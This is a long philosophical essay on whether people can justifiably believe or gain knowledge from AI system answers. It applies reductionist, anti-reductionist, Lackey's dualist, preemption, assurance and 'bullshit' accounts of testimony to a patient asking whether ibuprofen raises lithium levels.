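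2. Memory is therefore a "rational resource", something people use in reasoning and may rely on unless they have grounds for doubt. A thermometer is not a rational resource, because trusting it goes beyond reasoning.
3. Appel and Haken's program did the checking that they would have done by hand, only faster. They could in principle say at any moment which map it was on and what it was doing with it.
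4. So the program was a rational resource too. They could believe its output without a premise about the reliability of computers, though news of a malfunction would have defeated the belief.

Appel and Haken did test their program. Duede and Davey reply that the tests established that the machine was carrying out the intended reasoning, and that the reasoning itself supported the theorem. The distinction is subtle, since nobody should have accepted the printout if the tests had failed. The tests were like good eyesight when reading a proof, which you need to follow the argument but which isn't one of its premises.

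Duede and Davey then argue that a language model fails at the third step. Developers understand the training procedure well, but in general nobody can say what method the trained model uses to get from a question to an answer. They imagine a neural network that learns from examples to tell which graphs can be coloured with four colours, and classifies every test graph correctly. Someone then gives it Appel and Haken's 1,834 cases, and it classifies them all as four-colourable. Mathematicians would have strong evidence for the theorem, but it would be the kind of evidence a good instrument provides. The network would not have done their reasoning for them, and their confidence would rest on its record.

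An opaque model can still contribute to a priori knowledge if it writes a proof and a transparent program checks each step, as with the machine-checked proofs of 2026. The mathematicians then rely on the checker, and it doesn't matter how the model found the proof.

None of this helps the patient much. No program can prove from first principles that ibuprofen raises lithium levels, because the evidence comes from blood samples. A simple program that looked up pairs of drugs in a table would be transparent, and the patient could perhaps treat it as looking them up on their behalf, but they would still depend on whoever compiled the table. If a language model ran the program and described the result in its own words, the step between the table and the patient would again be opaque.

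A lack of transparency can't cancel the default by itself, though, because a colleague's brain is opaque too, and Burge allows you to believe a colleague who says that a theorem is true without knowing how the colleague arrived at it. The relevant difference must be that the colleague is a rational source, whereas Appel and Haken's program qualified only because it carried out the reasoning of people who were. If a language model were itself a rational source, Burge's 1993 argument would apply to it however opaque it was. Duede and Davey's conclusion holds for models considered as machines, but leaves open whether some models are also rational sources.

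### Norms that punish false statements

The last of the four grounds is that people who say false things face disapproval and lose others' trust, and they generally know this in advance. Graham has argued that norms against saying false things help explain why testimony is reliable, and Sanford Goldberg has argued that the norms of assertion entitle hearers to hold speakers responsible for what they say. Herbert (2025), in *Testimonial monitoring and the redundancy challenge*, relies on such norms to conclude that honest statements greatly outnumber dishonest ones, so a person who simply believed what others said would mostly form true beliefs.

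Concern for reputation doesn't restrain a model during a conversation. Training on ratings is a rough substitute, but it only discourages errors that raters notice. The company that offers the system does have a reputation and can lose customers or lawsuits, so it has a motive to reduce errors that are common, embarrassing or dangerous, probably including errors about a well-known drug interaction. But this puts little pressure on any single answer. When ChatGPT made up court cases in 2023, the judge fined the lawyers who had filed them, not OpenAI.

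This ground applies to AI systems better than Reid's or Coady's does, because companies belong to the same society as their users. But it applies unevenly, because a company soon hears about mistakes that users can easily discover but may suffer very little from those they can't. For example, a patient whose lithium level rises may never connect the symptoms with something an AI system wrote the week before.

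### Staying alert to defeaters

The standard objection to all these views is that they permit gullibility. They would allow you to believe an unknown blogger, or even a notebook that aliens dropped. Goldberg's example is Polyanna, who never considers that a speaker might be lying or mistaken. Erika tells her something, and there happens to be no reason to doubt it. Polyanna satisfies the simple rule, since she has no defeater. But she would have believed Erika even if there had been excellent reasons for doubt, so her belief does not seem justified.

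Goldberg and Henderson (2006), in *Monitoring and anti-reductionism in the epistemology of testimony*, answer the objection by requiring hearers to be sensitive to defeaters, meaning that they would notice and respond to any that were present. Fricker had treated the hearer's duty to monitor speakers as a reason to be a reductionist. Goldberg and Henderson agree that monitoring is needed but deny that only reductionists can require it. Polyanna fails their condition, but an ordinary hearer who meets it may believe the stranger from Spokane without any positive evidence of her honesty.

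Goldberg suggests that much of this monitoring is unconscious. Listeners compare what they hear with what they already believe, and notice a problem only when the two conflict. Herbert doubts that monitoring can be necessary if its only purpose is reliability. Blind trust is also reliable where most speakers are honest, and Herbert uses studies of lie detection to argue that monitoring works only in conditions where blind trust would work too. If so, Polyanna's fault must be something other than unreliability.

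Herbert's challenge depends on a high rate of honest speakers. It can't simply be applied to AI answers, because the corresponding rate would be the rate of true answers on the subject in question. But AI answers are also harder to monitor. A reader can't watch for fidgeting or a hesitant tone of voice, and is mainly left to compare the answer with what they already believe. A patient who has never studied pharmacology has few beliefs about lithium that an answer could contradict, so they could be as alert as Goldberg and Henderson require and still notice nothing wrong. The requirement does exclude a user who would keep believing the answer after the pharmacist objected or the link turned out to be dead.

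### What AI users already know

Some defeaters are present before the conversation begins. Many AI products display a notice that the system can make mistakes. Users may have read about fabricated references, seen published error rates or caught the system in an error themselves. Like the stranger's remark about having arrived in town an hour ago, these are reasons to doubt the speaker.

A bare notice weakens the reason for believing an answer only slightly. Pharmacists can make mistakes too, and could truthfully wear a badge saying so. The notice also appears under true and false answers alike, so it can't help anyone to tell them apart. An error rate is more informative, but like a benchmark score it averages over subjects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of the medical questions people ask a system are about common matters, on which it errs 1% of the time, and 10% are about rare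 ones, on which it errs 41% of the time. The overall rate is

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 41% = 5%

A patient who knew only the 5% figure would be a little too cautious about the common questions and far too trusting about the rare ones. The interaction between lithium and ibuprofen is well documented, so a question about it would probably be one of the common ones, but a patient without medical training might not know that.

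DuVall concludes that language models are not credible ordinary testifiers on an anti-reductionist view either. If this conclusion rests on models making errors, it is too sweeping to hold for every subject, because a known tendency to err on rare drug combinations is no reason to doubt the same system about the capital of Australia. These defeaters narrow whatever default of trust there is, and cancel it only where errors are frequent or a mistake would have serious consequences.

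People already limit their default trust in human speakers. The older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry restricts its central cases to matters like the time, simple directions and sports scores, where the facts are easy to know and there is little motive to deceive. Hearers are less trusting of very complicated directions or a remark like "Property taxes are regressive", and they learn to be wary of used-car salesmen. An anti-reductionist can therefore agree that the patient shouldn't believe a passer-by about lithium. For such a question, the evidence needed to overcome existing doubts about an AI system is much the same as the evidence Fricker would have required at the start.

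Oddly, ignorance might then preserve a hearer's entitlement to believe. Herbert reads Burge as holding that only reasons available to the hearer can defeat an entitlement. On that reading, a patient who has never heard that AI systems make things up is entitled to believe an answer that a better-informed patient should doubt. One could instead count the reasons a hearer *ought* to have, which would make the uninformed patient's belief unjustified if the patient could reasonably be expected to know about the errors. That expectation is usually reasonable when a notice about mistakes appears on the same screen as the answer.

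## Lackey's view that people learn from words, not beliefs

Many philosophers hold that a speaker can pass on knowledge only if the speaker has it. On this view, a patient could never learn about ibuprofen by taking the word of a system that knows nothing, even if the patient was justified in believing it. Jennifer Lackey argued against this view in *Learning from Words* (2008). She claimed that what hearers can learn depends on how reliable a speaker's statements are, regardless of what the speaker believes.

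The view she opposed is the transmission view. In an interview with Richard Marshall, Lackey compared it to a bucket brigade, in which each person needs a bucket of water to pass one on, and somebody must have got the water from outside the line. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry separates two claims:

- *Sufficiency:* if a speaker knows something, and a hearer believes it on the speaker's word and has no undefeated defeater, the hearer comes to know it too.
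- *Necessity:* a hearer knows something on a speaker's word only if the speaker knows it.

Supporters compare testimony with memory. You can't know by memory today that you locked the door yesterday if you didn't know it yesterday.

Lackey rejects both claims. She argues against sufficiency with the case of Quinn, who is as uncritical of his friend Kevin as Polyanna is of everyone. Kevin knows that he is moving to Brooklyn and tells Quinn so. Quinn arguably doesn't come to know it, because he would have believed Kevin whatever the evidence. The necessity claim matters more for AI. If it is true and language models know nothing, nobody could gain knowledge just by taking their word, however accurate they became.

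### Speakers who don't know what they say

Lackey's best-known counterexample to necessity is Stella, a devout creationist who teaches fourth grade:

1. Stella has read the textbooks on evolution, but her faith keeps her from believing them.
2. She thinks it her duty to teach what the evidence best supports, as Philosophy Now's review of *Learning from Words* explains, so she tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*.
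3. The children believe her.
4. Stella doesn't know that humans evolved in this way, because she doesn't believe it.
5. The children now seem to know it.

If the last two steps are right, a hearer can learn from a speaker who lacks the knowledge.

Another of Lackey's speakers, Bertha, always has false beliefs about certain animals but always makes true statements about them. Faulkner (2009), reviewing *Learning from Words*, describes the case using an ordered list of animals. A brain lesion makes Bertha believe, whenever she sees an animal on the list, that she is seeing the next one. A surgeon then alters the lesion so that whenever she means to name an animal, she names the one before it. If horse comes after cow on the list, then when Bertha sees a cow, she believes it is a horse but says "cow".

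Other speakers have a true belief but no justification for it. In one example, Persia's eye doctor tells her that some drops will make her vision unreliable for three hours. The doctor is usually right but wrong this time. Persia irrationally ignores the warning, sees a badger in the car park and later tells her friend Fred about it. The warning defeats her justification, so she doesn't know that there was a badger. Fred never heard the warning and has good reason to trust Persia, so he seems to know that there was one.

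Faulkner finds these arguments unconvincing. He accepts that Stella's pupils get their belief from her and that it is knowledge, but says it is knowledge because people earlier in the chain, the biologists behind her textbooks, had that knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony* states the revised claim more exactly, saying that the *first* speaker in the chain must know the fact in some way other than by testimony. Michael Dummett, Fricker and Burge have also held versions of this claim.

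Bertha is a harder case for the revised claim, because she is the first speaker and knows nothing about the animals. Faulkner agrees that people could learn from her, but says they would be using her as a thermometer, inferring the facts from her record, whereas in central cases of testimony people tell us what they believe. Lackey also describes a student who, because of philosophical doubt, no longer knows where the nearest café is but gives a passer-by correct directions. Faulkner responds similarly that either the doubt fades outside the classroom and the student knows after all, or the directions are a guess and the passer-by needs separate evidence that they are reliable.

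These replies save the transmission view by limiting it to distinctively testimonial knowledge. A patient deciding whether to take a tablet has little reason to care whether their knowledge is of that kind. But the patient does have to care whether there is evidence that the source's statements are reliable, which is Faulkner's condition for learning from Bertha.

### What the speaker and the hearer must each provide

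Lackey also requires something from the hearer, though less than most reductionists do. She called her position dualism and presented it in "It Takes Two to Tango" (2006) and again in the 2008 book. A hearer's belief is justified if the statement is reliable, the hearer has some positive reasons for accepting it, and no undefeated defeater counts against it. Because the statement's reliability also contributes to the justification, the hearer's reasons need only be good enough that relying on the speaker isn't irrational. This makes it easier to explain how a small child can learn from a parent.

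Lackey uses an example to show that good reasons are not enough by themselves. Helen, an excellent source on most things, is for once mistaken when she tells Fred that Pauline is an expert on wild birds. Pauline then tells Fred that albatrosses have the largest wingspan of any wild bird. This is true, but Pauline knows nothing about birds and believes it out of wishful thinking. Lackey concludes that Fred's belief is not justified, however good his reasons for trusting Pauline. A patient would be in Fred's position if a respected tester had recommended an AI system that guessed about drug interactions.

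Fred may be justified, since he has done everything anyone could ask of him. Faulkner suggests distinguishing two senses of "justified". Fred is justified in the weaker sense because it is reasonable for him to accept what Pauline says. The stronger sense requires that his reasons connect him with reliable testimony, and they do not. A reductionist could accept both conditions, so Faulkner calls dualism a sophisticated form of reductionism.

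The alien notebook example shows why Lackey wants the hearer to have reasons as well. Someone sees an alien drop what looks like a diary in English, and reads in it that tigers have eaten some of the inhabitants of the alien's planet. The book is in fact a diary, its language is English and its reports are reliable, but the reader has no evidence for or against any of this. Aliens might normally deceive strangers. Their language might look like English but use "not" to affirm things. The book might be science fiction. Lackey told Marshall that the reader should withhold belief, because for all they know these possibilities are as likely as the truth.

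A first-time chatbot user in 2022 was perhaps a little like this reader, although the chatbot was at least writing in real English. Most users now have more evidence to judge by. Lackey lists three kinds of evidence that people use to tell good testimony from bad: the context, the type of claim and the type of speaker. For example, people are rightly less critical of an astronomy lecture than of an astrology lecture. The patient may have noticed that a system answers well when it searches medical pages and badly when it has to recall an obscure reference. This experience could make it reasonable to believe the answer about ibuprofen, but Lackey's other condition would still apply, and the patient can't satisfy it by being careful.

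DuVall concludes that language models fail as ordinary testifiers on the dualist view too, but that they can be credible experts in limited circumstances. DuVall acknowledges that these verdicts are in tension. A dualist needs a single verdict even less than an anti-reductionist does, because the answer also depends on the hearer's reasons, which differ from person to person.

### What it means for an AI answer to be reliable

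If beliefs don't matter, Lackey's first condition can apply to a source that has no beliefs, but it still needs a definition of reliability. In *Unreliable Testimony*, Fricker distinguishes two. In the statistical sense, a method is reliable if a high proportion of its results are true. In the modal sense, it is reliable on an occasion if it could not easily have produced a similar but false belief. Someone who allows only forty minutes to cross London and reaches their seat at the opera as the lights go down has not used a reliable method in the modal sense, because they might easily have missed the first act. Fricker thinks this sense better captures why knowledge can't be a matter of luck.

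Fricker applies the test to the way a hearer forms beliefs, but one can also apply it to a source. The phrase "might easily have" applies almost literally to a language model, which usually picks each fragment of text partly at random and so can give different answers to the same question. Suppose that a system warns about ibuprofen in 19 out of 20 runs and calls it safe in the other. Being right 95% of the time on this question may be enough to make belief reasonable. But a patient who received the warning might have received the opposite answer on another run, so it is doubtful whether they *know* that ibuprofen can raise lithium levels. Wording creates the same problem. A patient might use brand names, or write "my doctor said ibuprofen was fine, didn't she?", which invites agreement. If such small changes would have reversed the answer, the patient was lucky in how they phrased the question.

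Repeating the same question is not a sufficient test. A system that says "yes, that can raise your lithium level" about every drug would be right about ibuprofen every time, however the patient phrased the question, because ibuprofen's effect on lithium doesn't change. But nobody could learn about ibuprofen from it. Fricker's definition avoids this problem by covering *similar* beliefs as well as the same one, so the relevant nearby cases must include other drugs, some of them drugs that don't raise lithium levels.

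Judging reliability from similar cases requires deciding which cases count as similar. Fricker gives the example of a mechanic who tells you only truths about your car but is wildly wrong about driving directions. Whether the mechanic counts as reliable depends on whether the test covers everything they say or only what they say about cars. Likewise, you may be reliable at adding small numbers and unreliable with long columns of large ones. Philosophers call this the generality problem. Any belief comes from a process that one can describe broadly or narrowly, and the reliability of the process changes with the description. One could describe the system that gave the patient's answer as answering questions, answering medical questions, or answering questions about well-known drug interactions after finding the label. Its error rate could be very different under each description.

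Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, proposes choosing the description based on how facts can reach the answer. Calling a system "reliable on medical questions" encourages people to assume that its success with published records extends to questions no record can answer. Reynolds describes an experiment to test this but reports no results from real systems. Researchers would give a model access to medical records, a measuring tool, or both, and ask it two sets of questions. The records should mainly help with questions like "Can ibuprofen raise lithium levels?", and the measuring tool with questions like "Is my own level safe today?" If the records helped equally with both, that would count against the distinction. The patient can already use the distinction, because the second question clearly requires a blood test.

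### Whether a model only inherits traces of knowledge

A defender of the transmission view could accept all this and still say that people learn from an AI system only what other people already knew. When a system finds the lithium label and reports it correctly, it is in roughly Stella's position. The regulator's staff knew about ibuprofen, and the system passed on their statement without having to believe it. An answer from the model's memory is less clear, since the model may have blended thousands of texts, some of them wrong. If a model writes a correct proof that nobody had found before, nobody knew the theorem beforehand. A reader can still come to know the theorem by following the proof, but on the revised view, someone who merely takes the model's word for it can't gain testimonial knowledge.

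The necessity claim resembles what epistemologists call counter-closure principles. The usual example is that you can know a conclusion by deducing it only if you know the premises. In *Counter-Closure Principles in the Age of Complex Software Systems*, Baggio asks whether such principles prevent AI systems from giving people knowledge or understanding that the systems themselves lack. Even the principle about inference is disputable. In an example from Ted Warfield, a speaker counts 53 people at a talk and concludes that 100 handouts will be enough. There are really 52, but one person changed seats and the speaker counted them twice. The premise is false, so the speaker doesn't know it, but the speaker surely does know that there are enough handouts. The conclusion is safe because small errors in the count wouldn't have affected it. If knowledge can come from an unknown premise, the necessity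 claim for testimony can't rest on a general rule that knowledge must come from knowledge, and needs its own defence.

Reynolds points out that text can shape a model without making it accurate. A large body of propaganda leaves traces as lasting as those of a scientific literature, but people revised the propaganda to make it more persuasive, not more accurate. To be accurate, a model needs to inherit the effect of corrections that people made by checking claims against the facts. Pharmacologists measured lithium levels, discarded mistaken ideas and rewrote their textbooks, and a model trained on those textbooks can benefit from the corrections without taking part in any. Reynolds calls this derivative answerability, and it partly explains how a source without knowledge could make reliable statements.

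Inherited corrections have two limits that matter to the patient. They stop when training stops, so an answer from the model's memory can't reflect a change the regulator made to its advice last week. Reynolds also expects training to preserve general patterns better than particulars such as quotations, identifiers and lists of authors, so a model could be right that ibuprofen raises lithium levels and still invent the study it cites. Searching can help with both problems, but only if it retrieves the right record. If the index is out of date, or the search returns only half a document or a passage that merely resembles the question in wording, the system would seem to have consulted a source but would have learned nothing useful from it.

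Another of Reynolds's examples complicates Lackey's idea that we learn from words. The sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" may come from a calibrated instrument, or from a model that writes it because reports of this type usually contain such numbers. The words are identical, and both statements may be true. Lackey can say that only the instrument's statement is reliable, but that difference depends on how each statement was produced, which a reader can't tell from the words.

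### Whether an expert's word should replace your own reasons

If the patient has good grounds for thinking an AI system more reliable than they are about drugs, they could add its answer to their own reasons or set those reasons aside. Linda Zagzebski defended the second policy for human authorities in 2012, adapting Joseph Raz's account of political authority. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, sets out the view before arguing against it. On this view, an authority's word gives you a *preemptive* reason, one that replaces your other reasons on the question. You still have them, but you no longer weigh them. Zagzebski compares this to stopping at a red light because the law requires it, without considering how much of a hurry you are in. The policy is justified if you conscientiously judge that you are more likely to reach the truth by believing the authority than by working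 it out yourself.

The main argument for preemption concerns track records. Suppose you first make up your own mind, then give the authority's view some extra weight. Where you end up agreeing with the authority, you make mistakes at the authority's rate. Where you still disagree, you make them at your own higher rate. Only full deference brings you down to the authority's rate on every question. Zagzebski also cites experiments in which a green light flashes 75% of the time and a red one 25%. Rats learn to predict green every time and are right 75% of the time. People tend to predict green on only 75% of the trials, so if their guesses are unrelated to the actual sequence they are right

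0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5%

of the time.

Lackey replies that this supports following the authority, but not ignoring everything else. You could do as well as the rats by treating the authority's word as evidence so strong that it normally outweighs your own. You could do better by following the authority except when you know it is wrong.

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates the reply. Suppose an AI system is right about 95% of yes-or-no questions like the patient's, and the patient's hunches are right 60% of the time. Assume that their errors are independent and that yes and no are equally likely beforehand. If they disagree, the probability that the system is right is

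(0.95 × 0.40) / (0.95 × 0.40 + 0.05 × 0.60) ≈ 93%

A patient who weighs the evidence correctly will therefore side with the system every time. If the disagreement is instead with a pharmacist who is right 98% of the time, the same calculation gives the system only a 28% chance of being right, and the patient should side with the pharmacist. Someone who had let the system's answer replace all their other reasons could not make this comparison. Lackey raises the same difficulty for two human authorities who contradict each other.

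A better defence of preemption is that people weigh evidence badly. Lackey concedes that this point is appealing, and gives the example of someone who is poor at recognizing sexism and has a colleague who is excellent at it. If that person weighs the colleague's judgment against their own, sexism may distort the weighing too. Similarly, a patient with a bad headache may give too much weight to having once taken ibuprofen without trouble. This is a good reason for the patient to adopt a firm rule against overriding medical advice on a hunch, but not a reason to disregard a pharmacist.

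Lackey's other objections concern authorities who don't deserve trust. Someone who grew up among white supremacists might conscientiously judge that the group's leaders are the best guide to the truth, and preemption would make it rational to believe them. Zagzebski answers that an outrageous claim can show that someone is no authority, as when a doctor prescribes 4,000 pills an hour for life. Lackey asks how the claim could seem outrageous, since you would have to compare it with the reasons you had set aside. In *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* (2021), she argued that preemption, even in modified versions, also fails to protect people from experts who prey on those who trust them. If you give your own reasons no weight against an expert's word, you also have to disregard your suspicion that the expert is exploiting you. Hexsel defends a narrower version of preemption,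 which allows people to disagree with an authority in a limited range of cases, and argues that it doesn't leave them defenseless against predatory experts. With AI, the worry would apply most directly to the company behind the system. A firm could train its system to recommend a sponsor's painkiller, and users who had stopped consulting their own reasons would be the least likely to notice.

Lackey thinks we should always treat experts as advisers and weigh their word with our other evidence. Juries already do this when experts testify for opposite sides. An adviser must be able to answer questions. In one of Lackey's examples, an oncologist tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer, relying solely on the word of a competent colleague. She hasn't seen the test results or heard the colleague's reasons. She may know the diagnosis, but she is in no position to assert it as an expert because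 she couldn't explain or defend it.

The adviser model helps people decide what to do with an AI answer, but is less helpful for choosing an AI system. Lackey suggests that even people who can't tell which expert is more reliable can tell who explains things clearly, listens well and keeps an open mind. Developers train chatbots on ratings that reward much the same qualities, and a chatbot can display them while being wrong. It can also produce an explanation for almost any answer, including a false one. Lackey also says that an adviser must be reliable, and this requirement has to matter more for AI systems.

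### Artificial authorities

Hauswald has argued that some AI systems can be "artificial epistemic authorities". Lange (2025) agrees in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, arguing that authority depends on being in a better position to reach the truth and able to help others reach it, rather than on having beliefs. Zagzebski, by contrast, starts with the authority of another person's *belief* and turns to testimony only later, as McMyler observes in *Epistemic Authority, Preemption, and Normative Power*. Lackey's move from beliefs to statements makes it easier to count an AI system as an authority, even though she rejects the deference that Zagzebski thinks authorities deserve.

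Others resist the comparison. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) denies that AI systems can have genuine expertise, however accurate their predictions are. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a thesis that discusses Hauswald's work, objects to revising concepts such as testimony to fit AI and argues that this does little to answer the important questions. The patient still has to decide how much weight to give the system's answer, whether or not the system is an "authority".

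Lange thinks preemption is even riskier with AI than with people. A system's good record can make users assume that it has already considered whatever they know. Lange therefore treats an AI answer as one reason among others. Users should withhold or reconsider their deference in four situations:

- the question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system;
- there is evidence of bias or recurring errors;
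- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees;
- the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Otherwise, they should defer. For a patient with no relevant evidence of their own, this rule gives much the same result as preemption. The two differ because of the last condition. Suppose the system says that a single tablet is probably fine, but the patient's latest blood test, which they didn't mention, put their lithium at 1.2 milliequivalents per litre, the top of the range for acute treatment. Full preemption would have the patient set that result aside, while Lange's rule lets them treat it as a reason to wait and ask a pharmacist.

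## The view that AI outputs are not testimony

Lackey's creationist teacher tells her class something even though she doesn't believe it. Many philosophers deny that anyone tells the patient anything when an AI system displays the sentence "ibuprofen can raise lithium levels". If they are right, rules about when to believe a speaker may not apply to that sentence, and the patient needs another kind of reason to believe it. But their arguments differ, and a system that fails one test for being a speaker could pass another.

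### No intention to tell anyone anything

In *Real and Fake Testimony*, the abstract of a talk at Oxford, Fricker (2023) took face-to-face telling as the basic case of testimony. Letters, broadcasts and anonymous web pages depart from it but still originate with a person. The output of Siri, Alexa, phone navigation and ChatGPT does not, and Fricker calls it "fake testimony". The systems' makers want this output to inform people, and it does so by imitating an act of communication that nobody performed. Fricker returned to the subject in *On the Metaphysical and Epistemic Contrasts between Human and AI Testimony* (2025).

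The argument assumes that testifying requires an intention to communicate, and that programs have no intentions. The first assumption has apparent exceptions. In *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, Freiman (2024) mentions Lackey's example of Sylvia Plath's diaries, which were published after her death. Readers learn about Plath's life from them, although she wasn't writing for readers. But Plath meant something by her sentences, so the diaries only weakly support the claim that a source with no intentions at all can testify. Lackey herself holds that testimonial beliefs come from persons, though she uses "person" broadly enough to include some animals.

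The second assumption is safe for a navigation voice, but less safe for a system that plans a search, reads several pages and rewrites its draft when two of them conflict. Such a system at least behaves as if it had aims, and philosophers disagree about whether such behaviour is enough for an intention. Even if it isn't, and the system's outputs are not real testimony, it doesn't follow that people should ignore them. Drivers follow the navigation voice every day and usually reach their destinations.

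### No one who takes responsibility

Richard Moran and Edward Hinchman proposed the assurance view in separate 2005 papers. Moran contrasts a person's word with a photograph, which is evidence of what happened whatever the photographer intended. Someone who tells you that something happened freely takes responsibility for its being true, and on Moran's account this is what gives you a reason to believe it. Hinchman describes telling as an invitation to trust. If a pharmacist tells a patient that ibuprofen is safe and it isn't, the patient can complain, "But you told me it was." On the assurance view, nobody can properly make this complaint to a language model, just as nobody can make it to a photograph.

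Lackey objected that eavesdroppers can learn things too. Suppose another customer on lithium overhears the pharmacist's warning. The pharmacist gave this customer no assurance, and the customer would have no right to complain if the warning were wrong. But this customer seems to have as good a reason as the patient to avoid ibuprofen. That suggests that the pharmacist's competence and honesty support both people's beliefs about ibuprofen, while the assurance gives the patient a claim against the pharmacist.

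Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue from responsibility in a different way. They rely on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who thinks that to assert something is to commit yourself to defending it, accepting what follows from it and acting accordingly. In one of Brandom's examples, a two-year-old walks into a room and announces that the house is on fire, but is not about to grab a favourite toy and run. The child has produced the words without grasping what they commit a speaker to. Sparrow and Flenady reason from there to AI:

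1. To assert something is to take responsibility for it.
2. Machines cannot be morally responsible for what they do.
3. So machines cannot assert anything, and their outputs are not testimony.
4. So either a person vouches for an output or it is worthless as evidence.

They defend the second step by arguing that machines lack a face and body in which people could recognize remorse or suffering. They add that the rest of the argument works for anyone who accepts the second step for other reasons. They think the gap is overlooked because someone, such as a manufacturer or regulator, has usually vouched for a machine before people use it.

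The fourth step is the hardest to accept, and another of Brandom's examples shows why. A trained parrot squawks "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. Brandom says the parrot isn't describing anything, but that a listener can still infer that something red is nearby, because the squawks reliably accompany red things. Sparrow and Flenady accept such inferences for AI too, and say that whoever draws them is responsible for them. But this stretches vouching to cover both a manufacturer who stands behind a product and a patient who relies on their own observations of it. If both count, AI answers can still have value without a responsible speaker, but patients who have nobody else to vouch for an answer believe it at their own risk.

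Part of the contrast with people has also weakened. Sparrow and Flenady remark that ChatGPT can report facts about the colour red but cannot stop at a red light. Driverless cars do stop at red lights, and an AI agent that warned the patient about ibuprofen could also leave it out of an online pharmacy order. Unlike the two-year-old, such a system would act in line with its claims. It still couldn't feel ashamed of a mistake, so these examples weaken the point about action more than the point about responsibility.

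Sparrow and Flenady's practical worry is more convincing. Someone who vouches for a machine needs a way to tell whether it is working, though not a full explanation of how it works. It can be enough that a person with a record of sound judgment has watched it perform reliably for a long time. If nobody has a way to tell, we may blame people for claims they never made and couldn't check. Sanford Goldberg has pointed out that when a computer gives false information, we blame the programmer or our own use of the program. But in the patient's case, no programmer wrote the sentence about ibuprofen, and a company that displays a notice that its system can make mistakes is doing nearly the opposite of vouching for it.

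### No concern for the truth

Magnus compared chatbots to Frankfurt's bullshitter, who doesn't care whether a statement is true. Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater developed the comparison in *ChatGPT Is Bullshit* (2024). They define bullshit as any utterance whose speaker is indifferent to its truth. They call it "hard" if the speaker also intends to mislead people about their aims, and "soft" otherwise. They count having no attitude towards the truth as indifference, so any output of a program without a mind would be soft bullshit.

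Fisher (2024), in *Large Language Models and Their Big Bullshit Potential*, thinks this view is roughly right but too hasty. Only a speaker can be indifferent to whether what they say is true. When the wind in the trees makes a sound like "shhh", it is not bullshitting, because it hasn't said anything. If a language model has no mind, the same seems to be true of the model. Fisher therefore defines "mindless bullshitting" without mentioning attitudes, as answering a factual question with a claim without first assessing whether the claim is true. Whether a model does this depends on how it works, which developers can change.

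In October 2023 Fisher asked ChatGPT to describe the time John Major, a former British prime minister, fell in a pond, though Fisher knew of no such event. ChatGPT produced a story set at a garden party in the summer of 1992, in which Major climbed out soaked and smiling in front of the photographers. In November the same request produced a reply that there was no record of the incident. Other users could still get false stories from similar requests, so the change may not have lasted. But it illustrates Fisher's view that a system stops bullshitting if it checks its draft against outside documents before the user sees it, or if it passes on a retrieved statement instead of generating one freely.

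By this definition, a system that checks its sentence about ibuprofen against the lithium label is not bullshitting. Fisher adds, however, that the checked answer need not be true and that the sources need not be good. A system that checked every medical answer against a crank's website would not be bullshitting, but it would be useless to the patient. A model that checks nothing will still almost always name Paris as the capital of France, because the text it learned from is nearly unanimous. The patient therefore can't infer from the bullshit charge how often a system is right. The charge does help explain Magnus's warning that good answers on familiar subjects are a poor guide to answers on obscure ones.

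### What else the belief could be

If the patient isn't believing a speaker, perhaps the patient is reading an instrument. Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, sets out Ernest Sosa's account of when a belief based on an instrument is justified. The instrument must be reliable in the situation, and the user must have some non-arbitrary basis for assuming so, such as a run of good results or other people's word. Lackey's conditions for testimony also require a reliable source and a hearer with some positive reasons, so patients must meet almost the same demands whether they treat the AI as an instrument or a speaker.

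AI systems are only partly comparable to instruments such as fuel gauges, where an engineer can trace each step from the level in the tank to the reading. Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, objects that theories built for gauges and indicator lights assess the device and the user's eyesight, but don't explain much about claims in ordinary language. Freiman also declines to call AI output testimony, because that would suggest that machines have intentions and bear responsibility. Christopher Green had argued that machines can testify, since the hearer forms a belief with the same content, by the same mental ability and with the same experience as when a person speaks. Freiman also rejects the idea that the people who wrote the training text are testifying as a group, because they didn't intend to tell the user anything.

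Freiman proposes a third category, technology-based belief. Its source is not human, as with an instrument, but its content comes in words, as with testimony. The later paper calls the output "AI-testimony" if it meets three conditions:

- it states a claim, or users can infer one from it;
- an AI generated it and software delivered it, with no person directly involved;
- receiving it feels similar to receiving testimony from a human.

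A defibrillator that plays a recorded instruction to attach the pads fails the second condition because a person composed the instruction. A phone that reads out a text message from your brother fails for the same reason. A virtual assistant that looks up the latest count of vaccine doses and puts it into a sentence meets the condition because nobody had that sentence in mind.

These conditions sort sources well enough, but they are too weak to support Freiman's further view that a user gains knowledge if the conditions hold and the claim is true. A system that picked its answer about ibuprofen by a virtual coin toss would satisfy every condition whenever the coin landed the right way. Iizuka makes the related complaint that nobody has worked out when technology-based belief is justified.

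Iizuka focuses on how the reader treats the output. A reader who takes it at face value treats the system as a testifier, while one who corrects it treats the system as an instrument. If you keep your clock ten minutes fast, for example, you can tell from a reading of 1:55 that the time is about 1:45, as long as the clock is *stable*, meaning that its error stays the same. Similarly, a researcher who knows that someone sees every colour inverted can learn that the sky is blue from hearing them call it yellow. Iizuka found that ChatGPT often translated "defeat", in its philosophical sense, with a Japanese word for losing, and a user who knows this can correct the translation.

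Correcting an output requires knowledge of how the system goes wrong, and the patient has little of that. For readers who take answers at face value but reject some of them, Iizuka gives a simple model. Let *a* be the share of answers that are true, and *b* the probability that the reader correctly judges an answer to be true or false. The probability that an answer the reader accepts is true is then

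ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b))

If a system is right 60% of the time and a reader judges correctly 90% of the time, this comes to about 93%. But a patient who knows nothing about pharmacology can only guess, so *b* is 50% and the result is 60%, the same as the system's own accuracy.

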